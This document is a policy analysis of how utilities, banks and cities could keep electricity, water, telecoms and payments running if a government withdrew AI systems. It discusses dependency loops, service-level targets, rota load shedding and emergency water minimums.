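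Monitoring can be harder to replace than forecasting because people can't watch everything at once. The California utility PG&E is pursuing a programme with 5.5 million meters, 600 infrared cameras and 1,600 weather stations that use AI to forecast fire risk, according to E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient*. If AI also screened the camera images and then became unavailable, people would have to watch 600 feeds. If each person could watch 20, that would take 30 people on every shift.

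Regulators are only starting to collect this information. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reported that the state's Public Service Commission had ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the extent of AI in their operations "remains unclear". The utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). They may not know everywhere they use AI. S&P Global (2026), drawing on a survey of utilities and oil and gas firms, found that the spread of AI had not always been planned or well managed. New York's inventory should include AI used for control and advice, but it will probably leave out lost skill and suppliers' use of AI unless the commission asks about them.

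### Water, food, telecoms and payments

CISA's guidance helps show where water treatment might depend on AI, but it is less useful for judging how common AI is, because it lists potential uses alongside established ones. Some modern controllers run small predictive models that detect anomalies or keep equipment in a safe state. Higher in the control system, models detect early signs of equipment trouble, predict when maintenance will be needed and recommend actions to operators. Large language models are mostly in business systems, outside the control network. Withdrawing frontier models might therefore leave the pumps unaffected but remove the software that schedules repairs, while a ban on all machine learning could affect both.

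Supermarket chains have less reason than grid operators to have someone approve each decision, because a wrong order usually means too much stock, while a wrong decision in a grid control room can black out a region. The planner should therefore ask each chain what share of its orders, and of its delivery routes, go out without anyone reviewing them. If the share is high, AI is controlling the process, even if the company calls it forecasting.

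For a telephone network, the equivalent figure is the share of changes to routing and equipment settings that software makes without an engineer's approval. The planner should also ask how many changes the network needs in a day. Ten engineers can't replace software that makes 50,000 small changes a day, but the network might not need most of those changes if it provided a lower level of service.

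Payment screening depends on AI in several ways. Galletti and Goldman explain that banks often use AI to filter and score activity before staff see any of it, and that banks have cut back the older manual and rule-based methods. AI controls the process when it blocks a card payment in the shop. When it flags a payment for an investigator, it only advises, but the investigator never sees the payments it didn't flag. General figures on banks' use of AI do little to show this dependence. In one 2025 survey, for example, 70% of respondents at big banks reported using chatbots, but a bank could lose its chatbots and still process payments.

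Financial supervisors have gone further than most regulators in addressing reliance on outside technology companies. In the United States, guidance from 2023 makes each bank responsible for managing the risks of the companies it uses, including AI providers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets supervisors directly oversee technology providers they designate as critical. It also requires banks and payment firms to test their digital resilience and report incidents in a common format.

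Direct oversight matters because a bank can manage its own risk sensibly and still add to a risk it shares with other banks. Suppose ten banks each use two AI providers, a main one and a backup, and all choose from the same three companies. That makes 20 contracts, so at least one company must serve seven or more banks. No bank could see this from its own records, but a supervisor with all ten banks' lists of providers could. Oversight might make that company more reliable, but it wouldn't help the banks if a government ordered the company to stop.

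### Official guidance on running without AI

CISA recommends that any process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and that operators set thresholds for switching to systems without AI. Its guidance says incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and contracts should state when the operator can disable AI features. Operators should also ask whether a product can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud. CISA advises against letting AI actively control equipment without human involvement, and says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

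All of this is voluntary, and the guidance sets no requirement for how soon a fallback must start, how much it must deliver or how long it must last. Its thresholds are meant for AI that has started performing badly, so the utility should add a government order and a provider's notice to the events that trigger the switch.

A useful test is whether an operator's vital systems can keep running when disconnected from every other network. A second guide, on cyberattacks, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and partners including CISA, advises operators to prepare for this and to map each link to vendors, cloud services and telephone carriers, including radio and satellite links. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, written for water utilities, also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan and removing any reliance on office computers that would make isolation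 fail.

Disconnecting a plant cuts off any AI that runs in the cloud, so an isolation drill also rehearses part of an AI withdrawal. It can reveal vendor connections that nobody had listed and show whether staff still know the manual procedures. The Australian guide recommends testing all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies. But a model inside a local controller would keep running during the drill, so staff would have to disable it separately. A short drill won't reveal whether the chlorine supplier depends on AI, because the utility can use chlorine it has in stock.

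### The closure rule

A water utility might pass every test so far and still fail when AI is withdrawn, because the electricity company failed its own tests. Under the *closure rule*, a function is therefore withdrawable only if its own fallback works and every supporting input the fallback needs is also withdrawable. The planner applies the rule to each input, then to that input's inputs, until no new ones appear. The name comes from mathematics, where a set is closed if following its links never leads outside it.

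An input must deliver enough for the functions that need it, soon enough and for long enough, even if it doesn't run normally. Under the Australian guide, operators identify their critical customers and set a delivery target to match, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day. If the city's waterworks needs 5 megawatts and its telephone exchanges need 2, the electricity fallback must supply at least 7. Each may have counted on the same 5 megawatts without knowing about the other. The same can happen with fuel, chemicals and repair contractors, which the guide warns operators will compete for in a crisis.

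Consider a simplified city with five functions. The table lists what each fallback needs from the others.

| Function | What its fallback needs |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Telecoms, to coordinate power stations and repair crews |
| Telecoms | Electricity |
| Water | Electricity, to run pumps |
| Fuel | Electricity, to run depot pumps; telecoms, to take orders |
| Payments | Electricity and telecoms |

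If only payments lacks a working fallback, the other four functions are unaffected, because none of them needs payments in this example. But if only telecoms lacks one, electricity fails the rule because it needs telecoms, and water, fuel and payments then fail too, so the city can't safely withdraw AI from any of the five. Money is therefore better spent on telecoms than on the water utility, even if water matters more to residents.

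### Finding and breaking a loop

Electricity and telecoms form a loop because each needs the other. If both have working fallbacks of their own, the closure rule alone doesn't determine whether they are withdrawable. The rule allows both to be withdrawable, since each would then have the other, but it also allows neither to be.

Both answers can be right. While the power is on, the telephones work and grid staff can use them to coordinate, so the grid and the telephones can keep each other running for weeks after AI is withdrawn. But if a storm causes a blackout during those weeks, neither can restart first, because restoring the grid requires telephones and the telephones require power.

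A planner can check for this by assuming that everything is off and marking every function that can start using only its own equipment and stocks. The planner then marks each function whose inputs all come from marked functions, and repeats this step until nothing changes. In the table, every function needs another one to start, so the planner can't mark any and the city can't restart.

Suppose the grid company installs a radio link, with its own batteries, between its control room, power stations and main substations. It can then begin restoring power without the public telephone network, so the planner marks electricity first. Telecoms comes next, followed by water, fuel and payments, so this one link makes the whole city restartable. This works only if the radios don't rely on a telephone carrier's towers, because otherwise electricity and telecoms would still each need the other to restart.

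Batteries at the telephone exchanges could also break the loop, if they last long enough. If restoring the grid takes 12 hours and the batteries last 8, the telephones fail before the work is done and it may stall. Batteries that last 24 hours would be enough, unless AI normally plans the restoration and people would need 30 hours to restore the grid without it. The grid company therefore has to time a restoration drill without AI before anyone decides what batteries to buy.

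Diesel generators at the exchanges would last longer but could create another loop. The generators need diesel, the fuel depot needs electricity to pump it, and the grid needs the exchanges. With 48 hours of diesel on site, the exchanges could outlast a 30-hour restoration. If restoration takes more than 48 hours, the depot needs its own generator or a way to pump by hand.

US government planning now includes this kind of failure. CISA's CI Fortify, a nonbinding initiative announced in May 2026, asks operators to assume that telecommunications, the internet and vendors may be unreliable in a crisis, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

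AI can create a circular dependency even if nobody orders a withdrawal. If a grid operator uses a cloud-hosted model to plan a restart after a blackout, the restart depends on a data centre, which itself needs electricity and telecoms. A data centre outside the region might still have power, but the control room would need a working connection to reach it. The operator can avoid this dependency with a printed restart plan and staff who have practised using it.

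## Full replacement or reduced service

How much each fallback must deliver depends on how much of normal life the government wants to preserve, so someone has to decide that before setting figures for individual functions. For example, a waterworks that supplies only kitchens and toilets needs less electricity than one that also supplies factories and gardens, because it runs fewer pumps.

### Four possible targets

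The table sets out four targets, from the least demanding to the most.

| Target | What continues | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Survival level | Drinking water, basic food, emergency medical care, policing | Most jobs, schooling and routine medical care |
| Stable society | Schools and clinics open, wages and pensions arrive | Many firms close or work part time |
| Economy at lower output | Most firms trade, with more staff and longer delays | Some income, choice and growth |
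| Full parity | Everything the AI did, at the same volume, speed and quality | Nothing except the cost of the fallback |

DSB separates the first two in a similar way. It uses "security" for protection against harms such as death, injury and illness, and "safety" for access to supplies whose absence could cause serious unrest and everyday problems. The match isn't exact, because DSB also counts losing democratic rights as a security matter, and a country could keep everyone alive without those rights.

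Whether a function needs full replacement or only reduced service also depends on how long the disruption lasts. A week without wages is a nuisance for most households, but after two months, people may be unable to buy food even if the shops have it.

Full parity is hard to define because AI changes what counts as normal. Suppose a food depot handled 1,000 orders a day before it adopted AI and handles 2,000 now. A fallback that perfectly restored the old way of working would deliver only 50% of what is now normal. The country managed without much AI in 2020, when the depot still had the staff to work that way and fewer shops relied on the depot. Parity also gets harder to achieve whenever the AI improves, so a fallback that achieves it this year could fall short next year even if it works just as well.

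### Standards that already accept less than normal

American hospitals plan for giving worse care than usual. The National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on Crisis Standards of Care for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) describes three levels of care. *Conventional care* is the everyday service. *Contingency care* begins when demand for staff, equipment or drugs starts to exceed supply, and it aims for results that are functionally equivalent to usual care. *Crisis care* begins when hospitals no longer have enough resources to achieve those results. Doctors then try to save the most lives overall, even if that is not best for an individual patient.

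Contingency care is a useful model for replacing AI. California's guidance, *CA COVID 19 Crisis Care Guidelines* (2023), gives the example of swapping one antibiotic for another that treats the same infections. A water utility does much the same if it replaces AI dosing with a fixed chlorine dose and hand tests. It uses more chlorine and labour, but the water is still safe. A fallback can therefore provide the same service less efficiently, so anyone who demands full replacement should explain whether they mean the same service or the same efficiency.

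According to the California guidance, conventional and contingency care are enough for most incidents. A general withdrawal of AI might be an exception, because every hospital would lose it on the same day. The National Academies warn that illness and death increase with each step from conventional to contingency to crisis care, so hospitals should move resources early enough that they never reach the crisis stage.

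Hospitals also need clear signals for changing grade and a clear rule for who decides. *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021), a National Academies workshop record, repeats a 2009 definition of crisis care as a "substantial change" in usual operations made necessary by a pervasive or catastrophic disaster. The 2009 report called for state governments to declare the change formally. A fallback plan needs a similar rule. Without one, a utility might drop to the survival level while it could still provide more, or maintain normal service until its stocks ran out.

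Business-continuity standards let each organisation choose its own level of service. The glossary in the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* defines the *minimum business continuity objective* as the lowest level of service an organisation finds acceptable for meeting its business objectives during a disruption. PECB, a certification body, gives an example in *key definitions used in iso 22301 and iso 22313* of a telephone company that aims to keep 50% of its capacity for basic voice calls and text messages. Naming the services to keep is as useful as setting the percentage. But the public may not accept the level a company chooses. For example, a carrier might want to prioritise the customers who pay most, while a city would want emergency calls to get through.

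British financial rules come closer to what a planner needs. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2022), which supervises banks and insurers, requires firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service. The tolerance must include a time limit and can also include a minimum output, such as a percentage of normal capacity that the firm must not fall below for a stated period. A firm can find the time limit by imagining longer and longer outages until one would endanger the firm, its policyholders or the financial system.

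The Prudential Regulation Authority requires firms to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability. This would work well for AI, because planners could set a level of fallback service without agreeing on how likely a government is to order AI's withdrawal. The regulator accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a bank can't trust its own data. The same is true of a waterworks that can pump plenty of water but can't tell whether the water is safe.

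A firm that also answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, which protects consumers, may need a second tolerance for the same service. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2021) helps insurers judge how badly a disruption affects customers. It distinguishes harm, which can include financial losses the firm can put right, from inconvenience, which is brief and costs the customer nothing. Slower deliveries and longer telephone queues would mostly be inconvenience, at least for the first few days, so a fallback needn't prevent them.

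For payments, the Bank of England has gone further and set a limit for the whole financial system. Even in a severe but plausible disruption, the system must be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024). Payments can therefore be delayed by hours, as long as they are completed that day. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 resilience test. The test focuses on cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, so it may not show what happens if banks lose the AI they use.

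None of these standards requires a higher level of service in a year-long disruption than in a week-long one. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether a fallback should deliver more in a longer disruption.

### The case for stopping at survival

A survival-level fallback needs fewer trained people than a fuller one, so it costs less and a government could have it sooner. For some functions, matching the AI service may be impossible at any price. For example, no bank could hire enough staff to check three million payments a day by hand. The other main argument for a reduced service is that the first units of service prevent most of the harm, because people give up the least important uses first.

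Research on blackouts partly supports this last argument. In a study reported by Newswise (2017), researchers asked 73 people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to imagine losing power for 24 hours on a hot summer weekend. Participants were willing to pay $0.75 per kilowatt-hour to run essentials such as lights and refrigerators, but only $0.51 for things like televisions. After they learned more about what a blackout would cost them, the figure for essentials rose to $1.20 and the other fell. Baik, who led the research, also found that people valued their first bit of electricity significantly more than their last.

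A system that gives every home a small amount of power during a blackout would cost about $100,000 for a line serving 2,500 customers, plus $50 for each meter, according to one study. That comes to $90 per customer, plus about $2 a year for upkeep. By the study's rough calculation, this would be cheaper than having every household buy a generator.

The study was small and asked about a hypothetical blackout lasting only a day. Even at the end of the survey, the essentials were worth perhaps two and a half to three times as much per unit as everything else ($1.20 against less than $0.51), so supplying only essentials would still mean a real loss. The costs are also a poor guide to AI fallbacks, because a utility buys a meter once but has to pay a standby operator every month.

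The first units of a reduced service prevent most of the harm only if they reach the most important uses. A limited electricity supply to every home lets each household choose its refrigerator over its television. If the utility can only switch off whole districts, a hospital may lose power along with a swimming pool. Some functions are also useless below a minimum level of output. Very low pressure in a water main can let contaminated groundwater in, which may be worse than a smaller supply at full pressure.

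### The case for more than survival

#### The withdrawal may last

People may be able to bear a survival level for two weeks but not for a year, and on the first day nobody may know how long the shutdown will last. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets no end date for a shutdown order. If the AI company asks for reconsideration, the Secretary of Homeland Security has five days to answer, and the request is considered refused if no answer comes. The company could then go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

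Supporters of the survival level can reply that it is only a starting point, and that a government can improve the service once it knows the withdrawal will last. That plan works only if the extra staff are already trained, or if the country can live at the survival level while they train.

#### Harm accumulates

A clinic can postpone check-ups for a fortnight, but after six months some of its patients will have cancers that a check-up would have caught. Over time, firms also run out of cash and unmaintained machines break down. But people also adapt. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) found that after Russia cut off Germany's gas in 2022, industry reduced its gas use by 26% and households by 17%. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production fell only slightly.

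Adaptation may be harder at the survival level, though. *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (Hassan, 2023) argues that good policy was essential to the German outcome, because the forecasts of manageable losses assumed that prices and incentives would still work. A government that could supply only the bare minimum would probably ration food and fuel by order, which would weaken the price signals that firms use to decide what to save. Firms also need telephones and payments to find new suppliers. Germany had both, and could import gas from elsewhere. Adaptation is the best answer to the worry about accumulating harm, but it therefore depends on having more than the survival level.

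#### The government will not dare to withdraw

If withdrawing the AI would leave people alive but wreck the economy, a government may refuse to order it, and whoever controls the AI keeps their leverage. Germany faced a similar choice in early 2022, when it was buying about 55% of its gas from Russia. According to Moll and colleagues, the government chose to keep importing because it feared an economic catastrophe. Many observers thought Germany was also softer on other sanctions and offered Ukraine less support than it might have, partly because it feared that Russia would cut supplies.

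Germany coped when the gas stopped anyway. Moll and colleagues calculate that it could also have coped with a cutoff at the end of March 2022, five months before the flow through the main pipeline ended. Assuming people used the same amount of gas as they actually did, its gas stores would have been about 25% full at the end of the next winter, instead of about 65%. Moll and colleagues were defending their own forecast, since they had argued in the original debate that the costs would be manageable.

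If they are right, the German government held back because it feared losses much larger than the real ones. A better fallback would not have solved that problem, because Germany already had a good enough one that its leaders didn't believe in. For AI, a modest fallback that ministers have seen working might reduce leverage more than an ambitious one that exists only in a plan. But if a fallback delivers only the survival level, ministers would be right to fear a long withdrawal.

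#### Poor and ill people go short first

A provider can meet an average service target while leaving some people with nothing. For example, a utility could meet a target of 50% by supplying half the city normally and cutting off the rest. The same shortage also affects people differently, because wealthy households can buy bottled water and generators, and a dialysis patient needs far more water than a healthy neighbour.

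Deciding who gets priority is difficult even for experts. The National Academies wanted the rules for crisis care to reflect the interests of all patients, especially the most vulnerable. But they found that a standard score of illness severity predicted survival poorly, particularly for people whose lungs were failing. They concluded that hospitals should not use the score to exclude those patients from critical care.

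Much of this problem is about how the supply is shared, so a plan can help without raising the total. It can guarantee each person a set amount, with more for people who are ill. The blackout researchers suggested subsidising very low-income customers by adding less than a dollar a month to everyone's bill. But a low total leaves little room for mistakes. If everyone gets just enough water to live on and the utility leaves a dialysis patient off its list of people who need more, the neighbours will have none to spare.

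### How likely must a catastrophe be?

A simple calculation shows how the fallback's level affects the decision to withdraw. Let *p* be the probability that leaving the AI running causes a catastrophe, and *L* the loss if it does. A government that wants to minimise expected losses should withdraw the AI if:

p × L > daily cost of withdrawal × number of days

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that losing the functions completely costs 1 unit a day and a catastrophe costs 1,000. With no fallback, a 30-day withdrawal costs 30 units, so *p* must exceed 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%.

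A fallback might instead deliver half of normal service. If harm is proportional to the shortfall, each day causes 0.5 units of harm and the threshold falls to 1.5%. If harm rises with the square of the shortfall, each day causes 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25 units, so the 30 days cause 7.5 units and the threshold falls to 0.75%. The square rule assumes that the first part of the service restored matters most, since restoring half of the service removes three quarters of the harm.

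The table gives the probability above which withdrawal is worthwhile.

| Service the fallback delivers | 30 days, proportional harm | 30 days, square rule | One year, proportional harm | One year, square rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 37% | 37% |
| 20% of normal | 2.4% | 1.9% | 29% | 23% |
| 50% of normal | 1.5% | 0.75% | 18% | 9% |
| 80% of normal | 0.6% | 0.12% | 7% | 1.5% |

An official who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% would not order even a 30-day withdrawal without a fallback. If a fallback could deliver half of normal service, the official would order the 30-day withdrawal under either rule. But half would be far too little for a one-year withdrawal. Under the square rule, the fallback would have to deliver about 77% of normal service to justify that order.

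A reduced level of service therefore makes a short withdrawal much easier to order, but may not make a long one possible. In a long withdrawal, half service prevents a great deal of harm and lowers the probability threshold for acting from 37% to 9%, but 9% is still high. A year at half service also costs three times as much as a month with no service.

The loss a country would suffer from withdrawal also limits what someone who controls the AI can demand. In the example, a threat to withhold it for a year could extract up to 365 units from a country without a fallback, and about 91 from one whose fallback provides half service.

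The thresholds depend heavily on *L*. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 units, every threshold would be ten times lower. If the loss were only 100, a government would need to be 91% sure before accepting a year at half service, and could never justify a year with no service. Nobody can measure *p* precisely either, so the calculation is more useful for comparing fallbacks than for deciding whether to withdraw on a particular day.

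It also assumes that withdrawal removes the danger completely and that each day of withdrawal does the same harm. If withdrawal removed only half the danger, each threshold would double. Accumulating harm would make later days worse, while adaptation would make them better.

### Levels that rise with time

A government can set different service levels for different stages of a withdrawal. Suppose a fallback delivers 50% of normal for the first 30 days, 75% for the next 60 and 90% for the rest of the year. Under the square rule, the losses in those periods are 7.5, 3.75 and 2.75 units, or 14 in total. The threshold for a year is then 1.4%, compared with 9% if the service stays at 50%. It is also slightly lower than the 1.9% for a constant 77%, even though the rising fallback starts at only 50%.

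Starting low saves money because the utility needs fewer people on standby. But if training takes 120 days, the increase on day 31 has to come from people who already know the work, such as recent retirees.

I think the survival level is the right minimum for the first days, but the plan as a whole should aim higher. By the end of the first month, the fallbacks should support a stable society, because unpaid wages and closed clinics would by then be doing serious damage. Any plan for a withdrawal of many months should show how output will rise further. Fully matching normal service is rarely worthwhile, because the last few per cent prevents little harm and may be the hardest to provide without AI.

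The level can also differ between functions. A waterworks must supply safe water within hours, while a school can close for a week or two but must then open properly. Functions that other fallbacks depend on, such as telephones, need a higher level than their direct value to households suggests. The levels must still be consistent with each other. Norway's are not quite consistent, because they provide nearly normal food but only an emergency ration of water. Planners can avoid such mismatches more easily by choosing one of the four targets for a given week and working out what it requires from each function. For example, schools can't open in week four if the plan gives them no water until week six.

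### Older or narrower AI as the fallback

An older model could deliver close to normal service at little cost, because staff already know how to work with it. Another option is a narrower model, such as one that only schedules pumps. It can't write code or send messages, so it lacks many of the abilities that might make a frontier model dangerous.

A replacement model may have the same fault that led to the original's withdrawal. A company often builds a new model with much the same data and training methods as the last one, so a flaw in those methods could affect both. The evidence for this comes mostly from analogy with ordinary software. The Bank of England warns that a problem in commonly used software can disrupt many financial firms at once, but it was not writing about successive versions of an AI model.

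Whether the objection holds depends on why the government withdrew the AI:

- If the provider has gone out of business or is in a dispute with the government, the fault isn't in the model. An older version from the same provider may be unavailable, but another company's model would do.
- If engineers trace the fault to a recent change, an earlier version without that change may be safe.
- If the fault comes from a training method that the whole industry uses, even another company's model could have it.
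- If the model is dangerous because of what it is able to do, a narrower model may be safe even if its makers used the same method.

On the first day, nobody may know which of these applies. An operator can prepare for that by keeping both an older model and a fallback without AI. Suppose the older model would deliver 90% of normal service, people and simple software would deliver 40%, and there is a 30% chance that the older model has the same fault and has to be switched off too. Under the square rule, the expected cost per day is:

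- older model only: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.31 units;
- people and simple software only: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 units;
- both: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.12 units.

Having both the older model and people with simple software cuts the expected cost to less than 40% of what either would cost alone. If the chance of a shared fault were above about 35%, the older model alone would be worse than people with simple software. The calculation leaves out any harm the older model does before someone notices the fault, which could be the largest cost. It is therefore safer to start with people and simple software, and bring in the older model once engineers have checked it for the fault. For a chlorine controller, that check might take days, and the utility would need enough operators to cover that time.

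An older model is also useful only if someone has kept it in working order. The provider may have retired it, or the utility's newer software may no longer connect to it. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve the model it shuts down, but doesn't itself require the company to keep an earlier version ready for customers. A utility that wants an earlier version available should require it in the contract, or keep a small model on its own computers and occasionally run the plant with it.

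## Levels for electricity, water and communications

The plan for each network has to state who gets full service, who gets it for part of the day, and what stops, because an operator can't run a network at 60% of normal just by turning everything down. If power stations produce less than customers use, even for a few seconds, the whole grid can fail. Water pipes need enough pressure to keep dirt out. A telephone network must exchange *signalling*, the messages that find a phone and set up a call, before it can carry any conversation.

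### Rationing electricity by rota

The generators on a grid turn in step, at a frequency of 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, they slow down. If the frequency falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, relays at substations cut off whole districts once the frequency drops below a set point. On 9 August 2019, after Britain lost several generators within moments of a lightning strike, relays cut off about a million customers, including Newcastle Airport. The relays follow a fixed rule, so they would still work without AI, but they cut off everything in a district, however important.

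If operators can see a shortage coming, they can choose whom to cut off. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), Britain's scheme for doing this, divides the customers of each local network into 18 blocks, each accounting for about 5% of demand. Protected sites are outside these blocks and account for the remaining demand, roughly a tenth. Engineers switch off as many blocks as the shortage requires, then reconnect them after about three hours and switch off others. The table shows how this affects an ordinary customer if the cuts continue around the clock.

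| Blocks off at once | Cut in demand | Average hours without power per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 15% | 4 |
| 6 | 30% | 8 |
| 9 | 45% | 12 |
| 12 | 60% | 16 |

The hours vary from day to day because the rota concentrates each block's cuts on three days of the week. With six blocks off at a time, a home in block A has no power for 12 hours on Monday, in four cuts each followed by three hours of power, and no block loses power for two periods in a row. With seven off, block K has no power for nine hours, from 15:30 on Monday to 00:30 on Tuesday. A 30% cut, with six blocks off, is a sensible limit for planning because beyond it a battery that lasts one period may not be enough.

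The daily routine is simple enough for people to run. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's grid, recommends a rota by 14:00 for the 24 hours from 00:30. Officials confirm it by 15:00, and the local network companies have their switching times by 17:30. The companies should be ready to start within 24 hours of a minister's decision. A separate industry procedure needs no emergency powers and can start with eight hours' warning.

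Faster cuts are less selective. When proposing a change to the rules, NESO explained that cuts of between 20% and 40% had to happen too quickly for engineers to use the rota's blocks. Engineers therefore couldn't spare critical sites, even where the equipment would have allowed it.

The UK Government puts protected sites in four tiers. The energy system's sites come first, because hospitals can't get power from a grid that has collapsed. Major hospitals come second. The third tier includes emergency control rooms, essential water and sewage works, large food factories, and telecoms sites and data centres of national importance. The fourth covers industrial plants that repeated power cuts would badly damage. Outside the top two tiers, a site must normally show that it can't rely on its own generator. It must also reduce its electricity use to what its critical function needs.

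Almost everyone else is on the rota. According to National Grid's *Rota load disconnections*, that includes homes on the Priority Services Register, a list of customers who need extra help. A planner who wants to protect someone on a home ventilator must therefore provide a battery or a place to go that has power.

Similarly, users in Norway who critically depend on power must arrange their own backup. The Norwegian government concluded that guaranteeing power completely would be barely possible and extremely expensive, according to DSB's *Vulnerability to power outage in urban vital societal functions*.

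### Running the grid without AI

Withdrawing AI would leave power stations intact, so it should cause a much smaller electricity shortage than a war or a drought. The size of the shortage depends on how well fixed rules can replace AI in three tasks.

The first is forecasting. Controllers can take demand on a similar recent day and adjust it for the weather, using forecasts from conventional weather models. They will make larger errors, so they will need more power stations ready to increase output. For example, the operator of a hypothetical grid with 10,000 megawatts of demand might keep enough reserve to cover the loss of its largest generator, 1,000 megawatts, plus three times the typical forecast error. If that error rises from 1% of demand to 2.5%, the reserve rises from 1,300 to 1,750 megawatts.

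The extra 450 megawatts of reserve is 4.5% of demand. If the grid has spare power stations, this reserve would cost $108,000 a day, at $10 per megawatt for each hour. If the grid has none to spare, the operator would have to switch off about one of the 18 blocks at the busiest times. If this grid also had 6,000 megawatts of wind turbines, and the typical error in forecasting their output rose from 5% to 12%, it would need another 1,260 megawatts of reserve.

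The next task is balancing supply and demand. Controllers schedule power stations from the cheapest to the most expensive until they cover expected demand and the reserve. During the day, they tell stations to produce more or less to correct for forecast errors. Between those instructions, a mechanical or electronic governor on each generator raises its output when the frequency falls. All of this predates AI, but the controllers of an older grid had perhaps a hundred large stations to call, while a modern grid may have thousands of batteries and solar farms. These need a fixed rule, such as having batteries charge overnight and discharge between 17:00 and 21:00, which wastes some of their value but means controllers don't have to telephone each site.

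The last task is finding faults. Without AI, a crew can split a damaged line in half, test which half has the fault, and repeat. Four tests are enough for a line with 16 sections. If each test takes half an hour, customers wait two hours instead of perhaps a few minutes. This takes time and crews but no extra reserve.

Withdrawing AI also reduces electricity demand, because the data centres that run it use a lot of power. This could offset some of the need for extra reserve, provided the data centres don't all stop at once. In July 2024 a fault in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to their own backup power together, which left the grid with a sudden surplus of 1,500 megawatts. A government ordering a general withdrawal should tell the grid operator first and have the data centres shut down in stages.

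### What long shortages are like

Ukraine has rationed electricity for much of the time since October 2022, when Russia began large-scale attacks on its power system. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, sets the size of the cut, and local companies switch off groups of customers on a published timetable. On 23 November 2022 an attack blacked out most of the country, and Kyiv also lost running water. The city restored the water the next day, though much of Kyiv still had no electricity.

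In the spring of 2024 Ukraine lost about 9,000 megawatts of generating capacity, half of its peak demand the previous winter. By July many households had power for half the day or less. That September, United Nations human rights monitors reported that experts expected cuts of four to 18 hours a day in the coming winter. In the British scheme, cuts of 18 hours a day would mean switching off 13 or 14 of the 18 blocks at a time.

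Generators, imported electricity and public shelters with heat and internet access helped people cope. The economy grew by about 3% in 2024, though it was recovering from a collapse two years earlier and received a great deal of foreign aid. The growth is evidence that a country can keep working for months on rationed power, but not that rationing does little harm. Outages stopped lifts, heating and water pumps in tall buildings, which hit old and disabled people hardest.

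An earlier attack is closer to a withdrawal of AI, because operators lost control of the equipment but most of it still worked. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, which restored power within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for months. A utility that has long relied on AI may not have staff who know how to do this, as these companies did.

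### How much water people need

Emergency standards for water range from a few litres per person a day to about a third of normal use. *Domestic water quantity, service level and health* (Howard, Bartram and colleagues, 2020) recommends the lowest amount, 5.3 litres for drinking alone, which is enough for a breastfeeding woman doing moderate work in warm weather. The WHO's *Technical Notes on Drinking-water, Sanitation and Hygiene in Emergencies* (2013) gives 7.5 to 15 litres for survival, including basic cooking and washing. Sphere's *Standard Requirements*, which draws on a widely used set of humanitarian standards, sets the minimum at 15 litres.

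In England and Wales, water companies have a legal duty to supply water by other means when the pipes fail. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Security and Emergency Measures Event* (2026) gives the minimum as 10 litres of drinking water per person per day for the first five days, and 20 after that. The five days begin when customers first lose their supply. Londoners normally use about 161 litres each per day, according to the city's emergency plan, *Water Supply Disruption Framework* (Reeves, 2022).

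| Litres per person per day | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Drinking only | Howard and colleagues |
| 7.5 to 15 | Drinking, basic cooking and basic hygiene | WHO |
| 10, then 20 after five days | Drinking water when pipes fail | Drinking Water Inspectorate |
| 15 | Drinking (2.5 to 3), cooking (3 to 6), personal hygiene (6 to 7) | Sphere |
| 20 | Drinking, cooking, and washing food, hands and faces | Howard and colleagues |
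| 50 | The same, plus baths and laundry at home | Howard and colleagues |
| 161 | Normal use in London | Reeves |

The evidence behind the emergency figures is weak. The UK Health Security Agency's *Minimum water requirements* searched for reviews of how much water people need over seven days in a disaster and found four. None had identified a study of the minimum needed to prevent deaths. Some recommended 15 to 20 litres a day, based mostly on expert opinion and existing guidelines. One review found no source for Sphere's figure. In a single study, young children were ill less often where people had more than about 19 litres a day. Planners should therefore treat 15 litres as a convention and prefer 20 if they have a choice.

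### A city of one million

At 15 litres each, a million people need 15,000 cubic metres of water a day. That is only 9% of what they would use at London's normal rate, but if the pipes are dry, delivering it would take 750 trips a day by tankers that carry 20 cubic metres each.

When the treatment works in the English town of Tunbridge Wells broke down in late November 2025, up to 60,170 people lost their water. South East Water, the local company, told the Drinking Water Inspectorate that at the peak it had 33 tankers making 198 trips a day. At the same six trips per tanker, the city of a million would need 125 tankers. This is only a rough guide, because the inspectorate doubts the company's tanker data and the tankers mostly refilled the network. Serving people in the street would probably be slower.

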